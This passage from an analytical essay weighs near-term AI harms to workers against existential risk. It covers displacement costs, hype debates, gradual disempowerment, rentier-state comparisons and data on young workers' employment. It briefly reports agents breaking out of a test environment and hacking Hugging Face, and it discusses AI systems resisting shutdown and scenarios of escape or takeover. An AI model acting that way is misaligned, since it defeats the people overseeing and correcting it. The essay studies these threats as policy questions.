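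Workers have a reason to care about how fast AI spreads, because the table's two columns show that losing a job in a weak market doubles the loss. If AI displaces a few people at a time, they look for work in a strong market, but displacing many at once could create a weak one. A million men like the one in the table would lose $70 billion in the strong market and $140 billion in the weak one.

Job loss can also shorten lives. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched Pennsylvanian employment records with death records. Among men with long service, death rates in the year after displacement were 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected. The increase shrank quickly but was still 10 to 15 per cent after 20 years. If that increase were permanent, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life.

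None of these studies is about AI. They cover long-serving workers at shrinking firms, many of them factories, and some of the loss came from giving up seniority that a newer employee wouldn't have had. On the other hand, a laid-off steelworker could sometimes find a similar job at another mill, while a translator may find that every employer has bought the same software. A graduate who can't find a first job because AI does the junior work also doesn't count as displaced.

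Greaves and MacAskill's figures also suggest an objection to putting workers' livelihoods first. If bednets save a life for $4,000, the $70,000 that one laid-off American loses in a strong labour market would save 17 lives. Anyone who wants to do the most good for people alive today should therefore put malaria ahead of layoffs in rich countries. To answer this, supporters of the near-term view have to treat livelihoods as a matter of justice as well as welfare. A company that profits by replacing its workers, and a government that lets it do so, may owe those workers something that they don't owe to strangers. Many of the workers at risk also live in poor countries, where few people have unemployment insurance and a lost wage does far more damage.

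### Replacement or pretext

People who defend workers against AI disagree about what it can do. Some expect it to replace workers on a large scale. Others think the industry exaggerates AI's abilities, and that employers use the exaggeration to cut pay and discipline staff. In public debate, people often treat the two groups as one.

People who expect AI to replace workers can cite the industry itself. In August 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’* (Nolan, 2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that Anthropic was preparing to tell investors its total addressable market was worth more than $30 trillion. That is the yearly revenue it would have if it won every possible customer. Anthropic had reportedly based the figure on all the work that AI models could do, rather than on what businesses spend on software. Alex Brunicki, a venture capital investor,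 told Nolan that the market for such products is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

The size of the $30 trillion figure supports his reading. It equals about a quarter of the world's yearly output and about 20 times the $1.5 trillion that businesses outside China spend each year on enterprise software, according to an analyst quoted in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). Customers' software budgets could not cover that, so much of the money would have to come from what they now pay people. Fried also reports that Anthropic takes in $6.6 million in revenue per employee, enough to pay 132 people $50,000 each.

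This is good evidence that the industry has a financial interest in replacing labour, but poor evidence that it will succeed. At the end of July, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion, or 0.2 per cent of the supposed $30 trillion market. Even the $200 billion a year it reportedly hopes to reach by the end of the decade would be less than 1 per cent. Nolan quotes the editor of an investment newsletter who called the $30 trillion claim "nonsense". Nolan also recalls that in 2019 Uber valued its own market at $6 trillion by counting every mile travelled by private car and public transport. Brunicki expects professional investors to treat Anthropic's number as a mission statement.

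Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who wrote *The AI Con* (2025), are among the best-known people who think AI's powers are exaggerated. They describe AI as elaborate autocomplete, which strings words together by statistical pattern without understanding them and often makes things up. Bender goes further in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the term doesn't refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or imminent. If she is right, it makes little sense to ask whether "AI" will take people's jobs, and more sense to ask what a particular program does and who wants to use it.

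On this view, AI can hurt workers even if it doesn't work well. In an interview with Hayes (2026), *AI Is Class Warfare. Workers Are Fighting Back*, Hanna says that AI "is leveraged as a cudgel against the working class". LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* explains how companies could do this by threatening to replace workers with AI to make them accept lower pay, harder work and less security. Some companies that claimed to have replaced staff with AI later quietly rehired them, or hired gig workers to do the same work. They may have believed their own claims or wanted an excuse to make the jobs more precarious. The threat can work as long as workers believe it, and they have more reason to believe it if they keep hearing that AI can do anything.

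One can accept the point about pay without denying that AI works. In *AI Isn’t Coming for Our Jobs. It’s Coming for Our Wages* (Jacobin, 2026), Nuno Teles argues that AI may create more jobs than it destroys in the short term, but that employers will use it to make work less skilled and hold wages down. He rejects predictions of a job apocalypse and the wish to stop the technology, which he thinks could get rid of drudgery if workers and the public controlled it.

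The low estimate of AI's abilities looks less plausible than it once did. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment, worked together and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nearly 2,000 customers pay Anthropic at least $1 million a year, and it is unlikely that all of them are wasting their money. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* criticises left-wing writers who dismiss the technology, and argues that people who dislike it can do something about it only if they pay attention to it. But the complaint about employers doesn't depend on AI being weak, because employers can threaten workers more credibly with a system that can do half of their job than with one that can do none of it.

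Another left-wing essay, *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. It treats "hype" as the charge that somebody has exaggerated what a machine can do, and argues that AI is also a set of political projects. If all the hype vanished overnight, "hardly any problem would be solved", because the people behind those projects would keep pursuing them.

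The right policy depends on whether AI will replace a large share of workers. If it will, governments need ways to pay people who have no job. If AI is mostly a pretext, they should strengthen bargaining rights and make employers prove what the software does. LPE Project wants policymakers to reject the story of replacement, and regards a collapse of the AI bubble as the real danger to millions of American jobs. Policymakers who follow this advice will be unprepared if mass displacement comes, while those who believe in replacement will have made employers' threats more credible if it doesn't.

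### Criti-hype

People who think AI's powers are exaggerated often say the same about its dangers. In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". Such criticism takes a company's claims about its product at face value but presents them as frightening instead of hopeful. A critic who warns that an app will control people's minds endorses the claim that the app is powerful, which the company wants investors and customers to believe.

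Richard Seymour applies the idea to warnings of extinction in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), a response to two researchers. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could become a superintelligence that escapes human control and causes human extinction. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at the company, supported him and put the chance of extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Seymour argues that such warnings make the industry's work seem supremely important, and so worth enormous investment, and that they give insiders a reason to keep building, since if conscientious people don't develop the technology, worse and less careful people will. He thinks this fantasy distracts from the damage AI is already doing, which is the distraction hypothesis.

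Seymour says he has no doubt that the two researchers believe what they say. But he argues that a language model, like a thermostat, has no goals of its own, and that researchers who speak of its goals are describing a regular pattern in its output. The theory of a rogue superintelligence, in his account, then treats this pattern as a real cause that can produce further goals, such as staying switched on.

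Unlike the argument about sales, this one would show that the danger is unreal if it succeeded. But it is not very convincing, because a system can do harm without an inner life. Wiener's bottle factory has no desires, yet it bankrupts its owner by following his instructions. A system that reliably acts in ways that keep it running is a problem for people who need to switch it off, whether or not philosophers would say it has a goal.

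Criti-hype is also a problem for some defenders of workers. Anyone who warns that AI will soon do all office work is repeating Anthropic's pitch to investors, but presenting it as a threat. Those who cite the $30 trillion figure as proof of coming job losses, while dismissing talk of extinction as marketing, need to explain why they trust the industry about one and not the other. Bender and Hanna avoid this problem because they doubt both claims.

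### Harm from AI that doesn't work well

Branko Marcetic's case for focusing on AI's present harms doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), he grants that people should worry about rogue agents and a future superintelligence, but thinks the debate about them largely misses the point. He argues that AI is already doing immense harm because people rush to use flawed technology and trust it too much, not because it is cleverer than they are.

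His leading example comes from CNN. In spring 2026 an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons programme among the cargo. Military planes had already taken off to support a boarding party when officials looked into the report and cancelled the operation. Marcetic also partly blames the American military's trust in Maven, a targeting tool made by Palantir, for a strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. Outside war, he describes students who hand their thinking over to AI and graduate without having learned their subject.

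These harms are serious, but they are not about livelihoods, and fixing them might do nothing for a clerk who has lost her job. The ship is also a poor example of a near-term harm. The AI was ordinary and the mistake happened this year, but Marcetic says it mattered because a war between the United States and China could turn nuclear and threaten the species. That is an argument about existential risk, and people who hold the long-horizon view could accept it unchanged.

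### AlgorithmWatch's more moderate position

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* is a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that investigates automated decisions. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) take long-term risks seriously and agree that future people matter, but they object to making superintelligence the main subject of AI policy and to the reasoning for doing so.

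One complaint is that people who assume superintelligence is coming stop treating it as a choice. They ask how to align it with human values, or make it pursue what people want, instead of asking which AI systems society wants and who should build them. This criticism is fair when applied to company leaders who say they know how to build superintelligence. It doesn't apply to campaigners who want governments to ban it, because they evidently don't think it is inevitable.

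Loi and colleagues also object to false precision. Repeated tosses can establish a coin's chance of landing heads, but estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rest on experts' personal judgement. Multiplying such an estimate by trillions of future lives produces a number that looks like a measurement. Loi and colleagues are right that it isn't one, and Greaves and MacAskill concede the same about estimates of the cost-effectiveness of AI safety. But a government still has to decide how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe or mass unemployment, even if it refuses to estimate the risk.

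Their deepest objection is moral. Expected-value calculations can easily include a small chance of saving trillions of people, but they have no good way to include dignity or justice, so they leave those out. On a view based on rights, benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. Loi and colleagues conclude that the two perspectives will stay at odds as long as longtermists use a method designed to override everything else. This applies to strong longtermism, but not to someone who counts only people alive now. On that narrower view, Bostrom put existential risk in the same broad range as poverty and disease.

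An approach based on rights protects people from discrimination and surveillance better than it protects their livelihoods. An employer who rejects a job applicant because of her race violates her rights, but an employer who makes a worker redundant because software now does her job usually doesn't, as long as it follows the required procedure. Someone who wants to use AlgorithmWatch's approach to defend workers' incomes would first have to argue for a stronger right to a livelihood than most countries recognise.

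Loi and colleagues also suggest how present harms could cause later catastrophes. In their account, human rights violations weaken democracies, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and without cooperation the world can't deal with existential threats. They consider this as plausible a route to collapse as an AI that pursues the wrong aim, and think longtermists neglect it because long causal chains are hard to model. They admit that it would take empirical research to show how common this bias is.

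### Phillips's reply

Phillips (2026), writing from the left in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, gives a sharp reply to the charge of criti-hype. He understands why the charge appeals to people. The technology industry has oversold cryptocurrency and the metaverse, and earlier warnings of doom, about overpopulation, the millennium bug and black holes from the Large Hadron Collider, did not come true. But he points out that in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the wolf does come. False alarms make people less likely to listen, but they don't show that the present danger is unreal. The millennium bug arguably supports him even better than he says, since so little went wrong partly because programmers spent years fixing the fault.

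Phillips also argues that many people who warn about AI, including independent academics, whistleblowers and regulators, have no stake in the industry. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has warned that AI could endanger the banking system. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body, has shifted its focus from ethical questions to cyberattacks and catastrophic risks.

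This answers the claim that concern about AI is only marketing. It gives less support to the fear of extinction, because a governor who worries about banks hasn't said that AI might kill everyone. Phillips accepts this and argues only that advanced AI could be far more dangerous than the sceptics allow, even if one finds extinction implausible. People outside the companies also don't necessarily judge the danger independently, since many researchers learned about it from the same few books and institutes.

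### When motives matter

A speaker's motive affects how much listeners should learn from a warning, but it doesn't settle whether the warning is true. Suppose you think there is a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, and then an AI executive warns of one. If the executive was 80 per cent likely to give the warning whether or not the danger was real, you should stay at 5 per cent. If the executive was 80 per cent likely to warn of a real danger but only 40 per cent likely to warn without one, you should move to about 10 per cent. In neither case should you go below 5 per cent, because a warning isn't evidence of safety even when the speaker profits from it.

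When critics show that executives gain from talk of extinction, they give a good reason to ignore the executives and look for evidence elsewhere. This criticism applies less to Coxon, who gave up his job. His resignation is evidence that he is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong, and people who already fear superintelligence may be more likely to work on AI safety.

Critics also need to show that the motive exists. If talk of extinction attracts investors, a company should emphasise it when it asks for money. Fried writes of Anthropic's S-1 filing that the company "wants every investor to know" that its product poses existential risks. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down. If he is right, this counts against Seymour's account. But even a prominent warning could be there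 for legal reasons, because American companies have to disclose serious risks when they sell shares.

Loi and colleagues suggest a different motive, arguing that AI companies like to discuss superintelligence because it doesn't threaten their profits. The companies keep making money if the AI stays under control, and money no longer matters if it doesn't. This may explain why they fund safety research, but it doesn't explain support for a pause or a ban, either of which would cost them a great deal. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI research until the United States had strict safety rules.

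Other criticisms do bear on whether the warnings are true. A record of failed predictions by the same people on the same subject is a reason to trust their next one less. Seymour argues that language models have no goals, and Phillips quotes the magazine publisher Nathan Robinson, who asks how AI would kill everyone. Both points are about the danger itself. People who warn of extinction have to answer these criticisms, regardless of who profits from the answer.

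Anthropic has a reason to tell investors that its models can do what lawyers and accountants do, whether or not they can, so its estimate of the market for its models should hardly change anyone's view of how many people will lose their jobs. It is better evidence when a company that claimed to have replaced its staff with AI has to hire them back, because the company had no wish to show that its claim was wrong.

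## The case that job loss and loss of human control are one problem

A claims clerk who loses her job to software and a researcher who fears that people will lose control of AI may be worried about two stages of the same process. On this view, governments and companies take notice of people partly because they need people's work. If AI does that work instead, people lose their wages and then their influence, which they may never regain.

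The weaker claim that the two concerns are connected is older. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the division into two camps a mistake. They argued that people who care about the long term should study present problems, because today's research, policies and partnerships could affect what happens much later, and that people who work on present problems could use the long-term camp's forecasting and contingency planning. These are good reasons for each camp to read the other's work, but showing that job loss and loss of control are one problem also requires explaining how the first leads to the second.

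### From lost work to lost power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a detailed explanation. Their title is their name for a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. In outline, it happens like this:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. A government needs workers, taxpayers, and soldiers who will obey. A company needs staff and customers.
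2. AI reduces that dependence. Companies that insist on human workers and managers lose business to companies that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states.
3. People lose bargaining power. A strike can't hurt an employer that runs without the strikers, and customers who earn no wages have little to spend.
4. Institutions drift away from what people want. They still pursue profit, revenue or security, but they can now get these without people living well.

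Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the influence people exert on purpose, by voting or boycotting, from the influence they have because society can't function without them. They suspect that the second kind matters more, and that people overlook it because nobody has seen a society without it. For example, states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated armies, and even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse to shoot.

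Suppose schooling a child costs a government $150,000 and raises the tax she will pay over her working life by $400,000. The government gains $250,000 even if its ministers care nothing about her. If AI will do the job she would have had, the government gets no extra tax and doesn't recover the $150,000. Ministers will then pay for her schooling only if they value education for its own sake or if voters make them.

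This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Butterick similarly argues in *Extinction-level capitalism* that AI could corrode liberal democracy by concentrating capital, without any malfunction or malign actor.

The second step, though, needs AI that can do nearly everything. A lawyer whose software does half her tasks may become more valuable to her firm. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. As computing power grows, the economy automates every task that growth depends on. Growth then no longer depends on people, though they may still have jobs doing some inessential tasks. Wages end up tied to the cost of the computing that could replace the worker. If that computing costs $40 an hour today and the price halves every year, it will cost $1.25 an hour in five years.

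Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people live comfortably on dividends or state payments while more and more of the economy serves purposes they didn't choose. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities, which could end in human extinction. State payments would help with income, but they would also make citizens dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

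*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as an existential catastrophe only if people have lost their practical ability to challenge important decisions and change how AI is used, and have no realistic way of ever recovering it. A country with 40 per cent unemployment meets neither condition if its voters can still throw out the government and rewrite its AI laws. So even severe job losses would establish only the early steps of the argument.

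### Three versions of the argument

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) describe a simpler scenario, in which humans stay in charge. They argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people can threaten those organisations' hold on power. AI that replaces labour removes the first reason and may weaken the second. Parents may still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine think that nobody with money would have an incentive to fund the schools. They expect a small number of companies and officials to take nearly all the gains, and most people to depend on charity at best.

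In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts two routes to catastrophe. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources because it was told to make as many paperclips as possible. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken societies until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates the second route with an imagined 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. Manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and rights violations have eroded public trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can't cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

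| | What job loss does | Who loses power | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Makes institutions less dependent on people | Eventually everyone, including leaders | Institutions drift permanently out of human control |
| Drago and Laine | Ends the return on investing in people | Most people, but not the few who control AI | A rich elite neglects everyone else |
| Kasirzadeh | Adds to several other strains on society | Everyone whose society collapses | A shock sets off a global breakdown |

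These versions of the argument depend on job loss to different degrees. If AI created as many good jobs as it destroyed, Drago and Laine would have almost no argument left. Kulveit and colleagues would have a weaker one, though they also worry about AI replacing officials, soldiers and the people who make culture. The cyberattack in Kasirzadeh's scenario could still happen without unemployment.

Her weakest claim is that the collapse would be permanent. She considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic shows only that a shock can spread worldwide, and most of the economies it disrupted recovered.

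### How existing AI could make other catastrophes more likely

AI may also raise existential risk without replacing anyone or becoming much more capable. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) uses Toby Ord's term "risk factor" for something that makes a catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might push them to use nuclear or biological weapons.

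They argue that algorithms that choose what people see on social media can spread falsehoods about vaccines, which would weaken the response to a worse pandemic than COVID-19. The same algorithms can polarise voters until legislatures fail to pass laws on climate change or other dangers. Rivalry over AI between nuclear powers could raise the chance of a first strike, and could also lead developers to neglect safety when they build more advanced systems. AI surveillance could help a repressive government last indefinitely.

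This supports the broad version of the combined view, since reducing some of AI's present harms should also lower existential risk. It offers little evidence about livelihoods, because none of these connections involves unemployment. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also set aside most of AI's benefits and don't estimate its net effect. For example, AI that speeds up vaccine development might lower the risk from pandemics by more than misinformation raises it.

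### What oil states show

No government has yet replaced its people with AI, but some governments have long had an income that doesn't come from their citizens' work. Political scientists call these rentier states. Many of them suffer from the resource curse, meaning that their people end up poorer than people in countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine named the intelligence curse after the resource curse.

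Equatorial Guinea is close to what Drago and Laine fear. According to research they quote by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, President Teodoro Obiang's small circle monopolises the country's oil wealth. The government provides few services apart from security, and most people live in abject poverty. Of every 1,000 children born, 263 died young in 1971, and 109 still did in 2010.

Norway found oil too, and its people have done very well out of it. Its government invests the revenue in a fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. UCLA Luskin's *Can Norway Keep Its Democratic Edge Amid Rising Inequality?* reports that the country's democratic accountability has remained remarkably high. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with an honest civil service and a critical press, so it had institutions that could control the money before it arrived. A 2019 study by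 Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, suggests that these institutions helped protect it. Most countries became less democratic after finding oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

A government that doesn't need to tax its people may neglect them, but good institutions can prevent this. If AI revenue affects governments the way oil revenue does, countries should strengthen those institutions before their governments depend on AI profits.

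Norway is a poor test of the full argument, however, because it has always needed its workers. Oil brings in only about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, and New Left Review describes how the industry developed in an economy that already had strong manufacturing and mining and powerful trade unions. Norwegian institutions survived when part of the state's income did not depend on citizens, but nobody knows whether they would survive if almost none of it did.

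Oman was an autocracy like Equatorial Guinea, with about the same resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 between 1995 and 2014. Yet its child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share the wealth when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that the threat would remain credible with AI, since a ruler with automated surveillance and drones could detect and crush an uprising. If they are right, AI is more dangerous than oil, because a ruler who relies on oil still needs people to guard it.

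The comparison with oil states may fail altogether when the owners of AI are foreign. An oil state can collect the money because the oil lies under its own territory. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a United Kingdom in which the lasting profits from automation go to foreign owners of AI as licence fees. British companies deduct the fees from their taxable profits, so ordinary corporation tax raises almost nothing from those profits. Unlike a rich state that ignores its people, a government in that position might neglect them because it was short of money. The comparison fits better for the few countries where the AI companies are based.

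Drago and Laine offer a way to check their prediction. They expect the curse to take hold when governments' accounts start to look like those of oil states, with most of the money coming from AI companies and the businesses that serve them. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue.

### Voting without working

The obvious objection is that people who lose their jobs can still vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal article on liability for AI agents, argues this in response to the fear of gradual disempowerment. It says people will still elect representatives and regulate AI, and can vote to redistribute its profits, especially to those who lose their jobs to it.

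Retired people are good evidence for this. *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security* (Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) argues that old people are more single-minded in politics because they don't work, and that this helps them win larger pensions. It finds support for both claims in surveys and public accounts from many countries. In the United States, the typical voter is 55 or 56 in non-presidential elections and 65 in primaries, according to Harvard Gazette's *Why we need to break the grip of ‘oldigarchy’* (2026). The Political Quarterly describes governments in ageing democracies that protect pensions and underinvest in the skills of the young.

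Governments often tax workers to pay pensioners, because pensioners vote. If governments mainly served the people whose work and taxes they relied on, they would favour workers instead. People who lost their jobs to AI would also have votes, along with free time and one overriding interest in common.

Defenders of the mechanism can answer that retired people live in societies that still depend on labour. Their children work, and soldiers and officials come from families like theirs. Many also have substantial wealth. According to the Harvard Gazette article, ageing Americans control the biggest bank accounts and stock portfolios. A 25-year-old who never finds a first job would have no such savings. Still, pensioners show that people can keep political power for decades after employers stop needing them, as long as elections are real.

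The main disagreement is over whether elections would still decide anything. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a society in which people keep their voting rights and formal authority but no longer make the decisions. Officials find human deliberation slow and delegate more to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to question its decisions, which makes further delegation look sensible. British kings are a precedent, since they still approve laws but have no real say over them. But kings lost their power through civil war and revolution and knew they were losing it, while the scenario requires voters to give up theirs with much less resistance.

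### Living on shares

People could also keep economic power by owning the companies that replace them. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes from 2025, the researcher Tom Davidson argues that when wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. He adds that if AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax more than half of them and give the money to people. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out that shareholders already profit from companies whose work they barely follow.

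Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterexample from Beren Millidge. England's landed aristocrats owned most of the important assets when the industrial revolution began, but they lost power to entrepreneurs because the new wealth grew outside their holdings. Shares also keep their value only if the state is willing to enforce their owners' rights. A worker who loses her savings today can go back to work, but someone who lived entirely on dividends would have no other income if they stopped.

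Davidson concedes that only a small fraction of people own enough capital to live on, which is the point that matters most to workers. He concludes that a few people would end up with extreme power, not that all humans would lose power. He finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose control of AI that did what they wanted, because they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and are few enough to reach an agreement. He guesses that well-behaved AI is about ten times less likely to disempower all humans than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims is to occur.

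This is a serious objection to Kulveit and colleagues, whose argument requires even the elite to lose out eventually. One possible answer is that leaders compete too hard to stop, or settle for being powerful during their own lifetimes. The two sides' guesses are far apart. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, believes there is a 50 per cent chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result. Neither he nor Davidson can derive such a number from data.

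But the objection barely weakens the combined view. It makes no difference to the clerk whether power goes to machines or to their owners. If nobody could ever remove those owners from power, that would also count as an existential catastrophe.

### People may fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe societies that slide towards disaster without meaningful opposition, with every feedback making matters worse. Jedlička argues that real societies also push back, and that fear of advanced AI may cause major social conflict before the AI arrives. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

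Davidson adds that a coup or an AI takeover might succeed before anyone could respond, whereas a gradual loss of influence would give people years to understand it and act.

Both points make the outcome less certain than the four steps suggest, but resistance could still fail. Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would spend their growing profits on lobbying, and that countries that held back would fall behind those that didn't. Resistance would also get harder with time, because strikes can limit automation only while employers still need the workers. People who wait for proof that they are losing influence may therefore have little left by the time they get it.

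### Sudden catastrophe

The combined view doesn't cover every danger. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one critic argued that AI able to automate the whole economy would already be dangerously capable. The critic expects developers to build superintelligence without understanding how it works and the superintelligence to "get rid of us", which would leave little reason to worry about wages afterwards.

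Protecting workers' bargaining power wouldn't stop such a system. Kasirzadeh accepts that the two routes need different safeguards. For decisive risks, she recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants many regulators, each watching one sector and sharing what they find, much as regulators look for weaknesses that could bring down the whole financial system.

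The order of events partly determines which route deserves more attention. If AI can do most jobs for years before it could overpower anyone, people might lose their influence long before a sudden catastrophe became possible. If it instead goes from useful assistant to superintelligence within months, the catastrophe could come while most people still had jobs.

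## What AI has done to jobs and pay so far

AI has not yet caused the mass displacement that supporters of the near-term and combined views fear. American unemployment stood at 4.2 per cent in June 2026, a level the Federal Reserve associates with full employment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). Economists are instead arguing about whether AI has begun to shut young people out of certain office jobs.

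### Measuring exposure to AI

Economists can't observe how many people employers would have hired without AI, so they compare occupations by their AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or is already used for. Under a widely used scoring system by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double a worker's speed, 0.5 if the model would need extra software to do so, and 0 otherwise. A clerk who splits her time equally between three tasks that score 1, 0.5 and 0 has an exposure of 0.5.

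This score reflects what AI could do. Anthropic combined it with records of how people use Claude at work, counting a task fully if Claude does it alone and as half if Claude helps a person do it. Language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33 per cent. Computer programmers ranked highest, at 75 per cent, while 30 per cent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had no measurable exposure. These records cover only Claude, so a job whose workers mostly use a rival's chatbot will look less exposed than it is.

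High exposure to AI doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs, because a worker who gets more done may be worth more to her employer. In Anthropic's comparison, exposed workers earned 47 per cent more than unexposed workers and were almost four times as likely to have a graduate degree. Anything else that has happened to well-paid office workers since 2022 can therefore look like an effect of AI.

### The shortfall among young workers

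Much of the debate is about records from the payroll company ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million Americans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used these records up to September 2025. They found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 per cent relative to the least exposed, after allowing for shocks that hit whole firms.

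Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) revised their paper in August to include data up to June 2026. They followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms, and sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Their starting point is November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
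| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

If young people's employment in exposed jobs had kept pace with the rest, it would have risen from 100 to 110. Instead, it fell to 89, 19 per cent below 110. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The 19 per cent is a simple comparison, while the earlier 16 per cent came from a statistical model, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how fast the gap has grown. The gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 by the simple comparison.

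The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people for exposed jobs. Young workers in those jobs did not lose them more often, and they left them less often. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks outright, and stayed flat or rose where they mostly use it for help. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI can replace knowledge from textbooks more easily than knowledge from practice, and new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge.

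They call these patterns early indicators and don't claim that AI caused them. The pandemic complicates the comparison, because exposed jobs for the young boomed in 2020 relative to unexposed ones, and the gap later closed. The relative position of the most exposed jobs has fallen by about 30 percentage points since its peak in mid-2020. About 13 of those points undid the boom, and the other 17 took exposed jobs below their 2018 and 2019 level. A return to normal would have ended in late 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years.

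Education is harder to account for. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare only occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. In a sample of firms that starts in 2021, it shrinks from 19 to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The data can't show whether this adjustment removes part of AI's real effect, because AI replaces what people learn at university, or correctly removes an effect of the pandemic, because it damaged students' education.

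The most serious doubt about the ADP figures is whether they represent the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the young workers most and least exposed to AI grew by about 13 points in the ADP sample. It grew by only 2 points in a large government survey, and that estimate's margin of error includes no change. The ADP clients in the sample are larger than the typical firm and employ more people in exposed occupations, so the effect may be real at such firms but much weaker elsewhere.

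### Remote work and interest rates

Other economists point to causes besides AI. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), David Deming of Harvard says junior hiring seems to have started falling about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he suspects remote work. The New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done from home, which may be the same jobs that AI can do. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* describes a study that attributes the decline to rising interest rates, because job advertisements in occupations exposed to AI also began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

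Both explanations fit the start of the decline well. They fit the later period less well, because the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. The gap also persists when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for remote work and interest rates, and when they exclude technology firms. Remote work and AI could both be contributing to the decline, and their effects would be hard to separate because they affect many of the same occupations.

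### Firms that adopted AI

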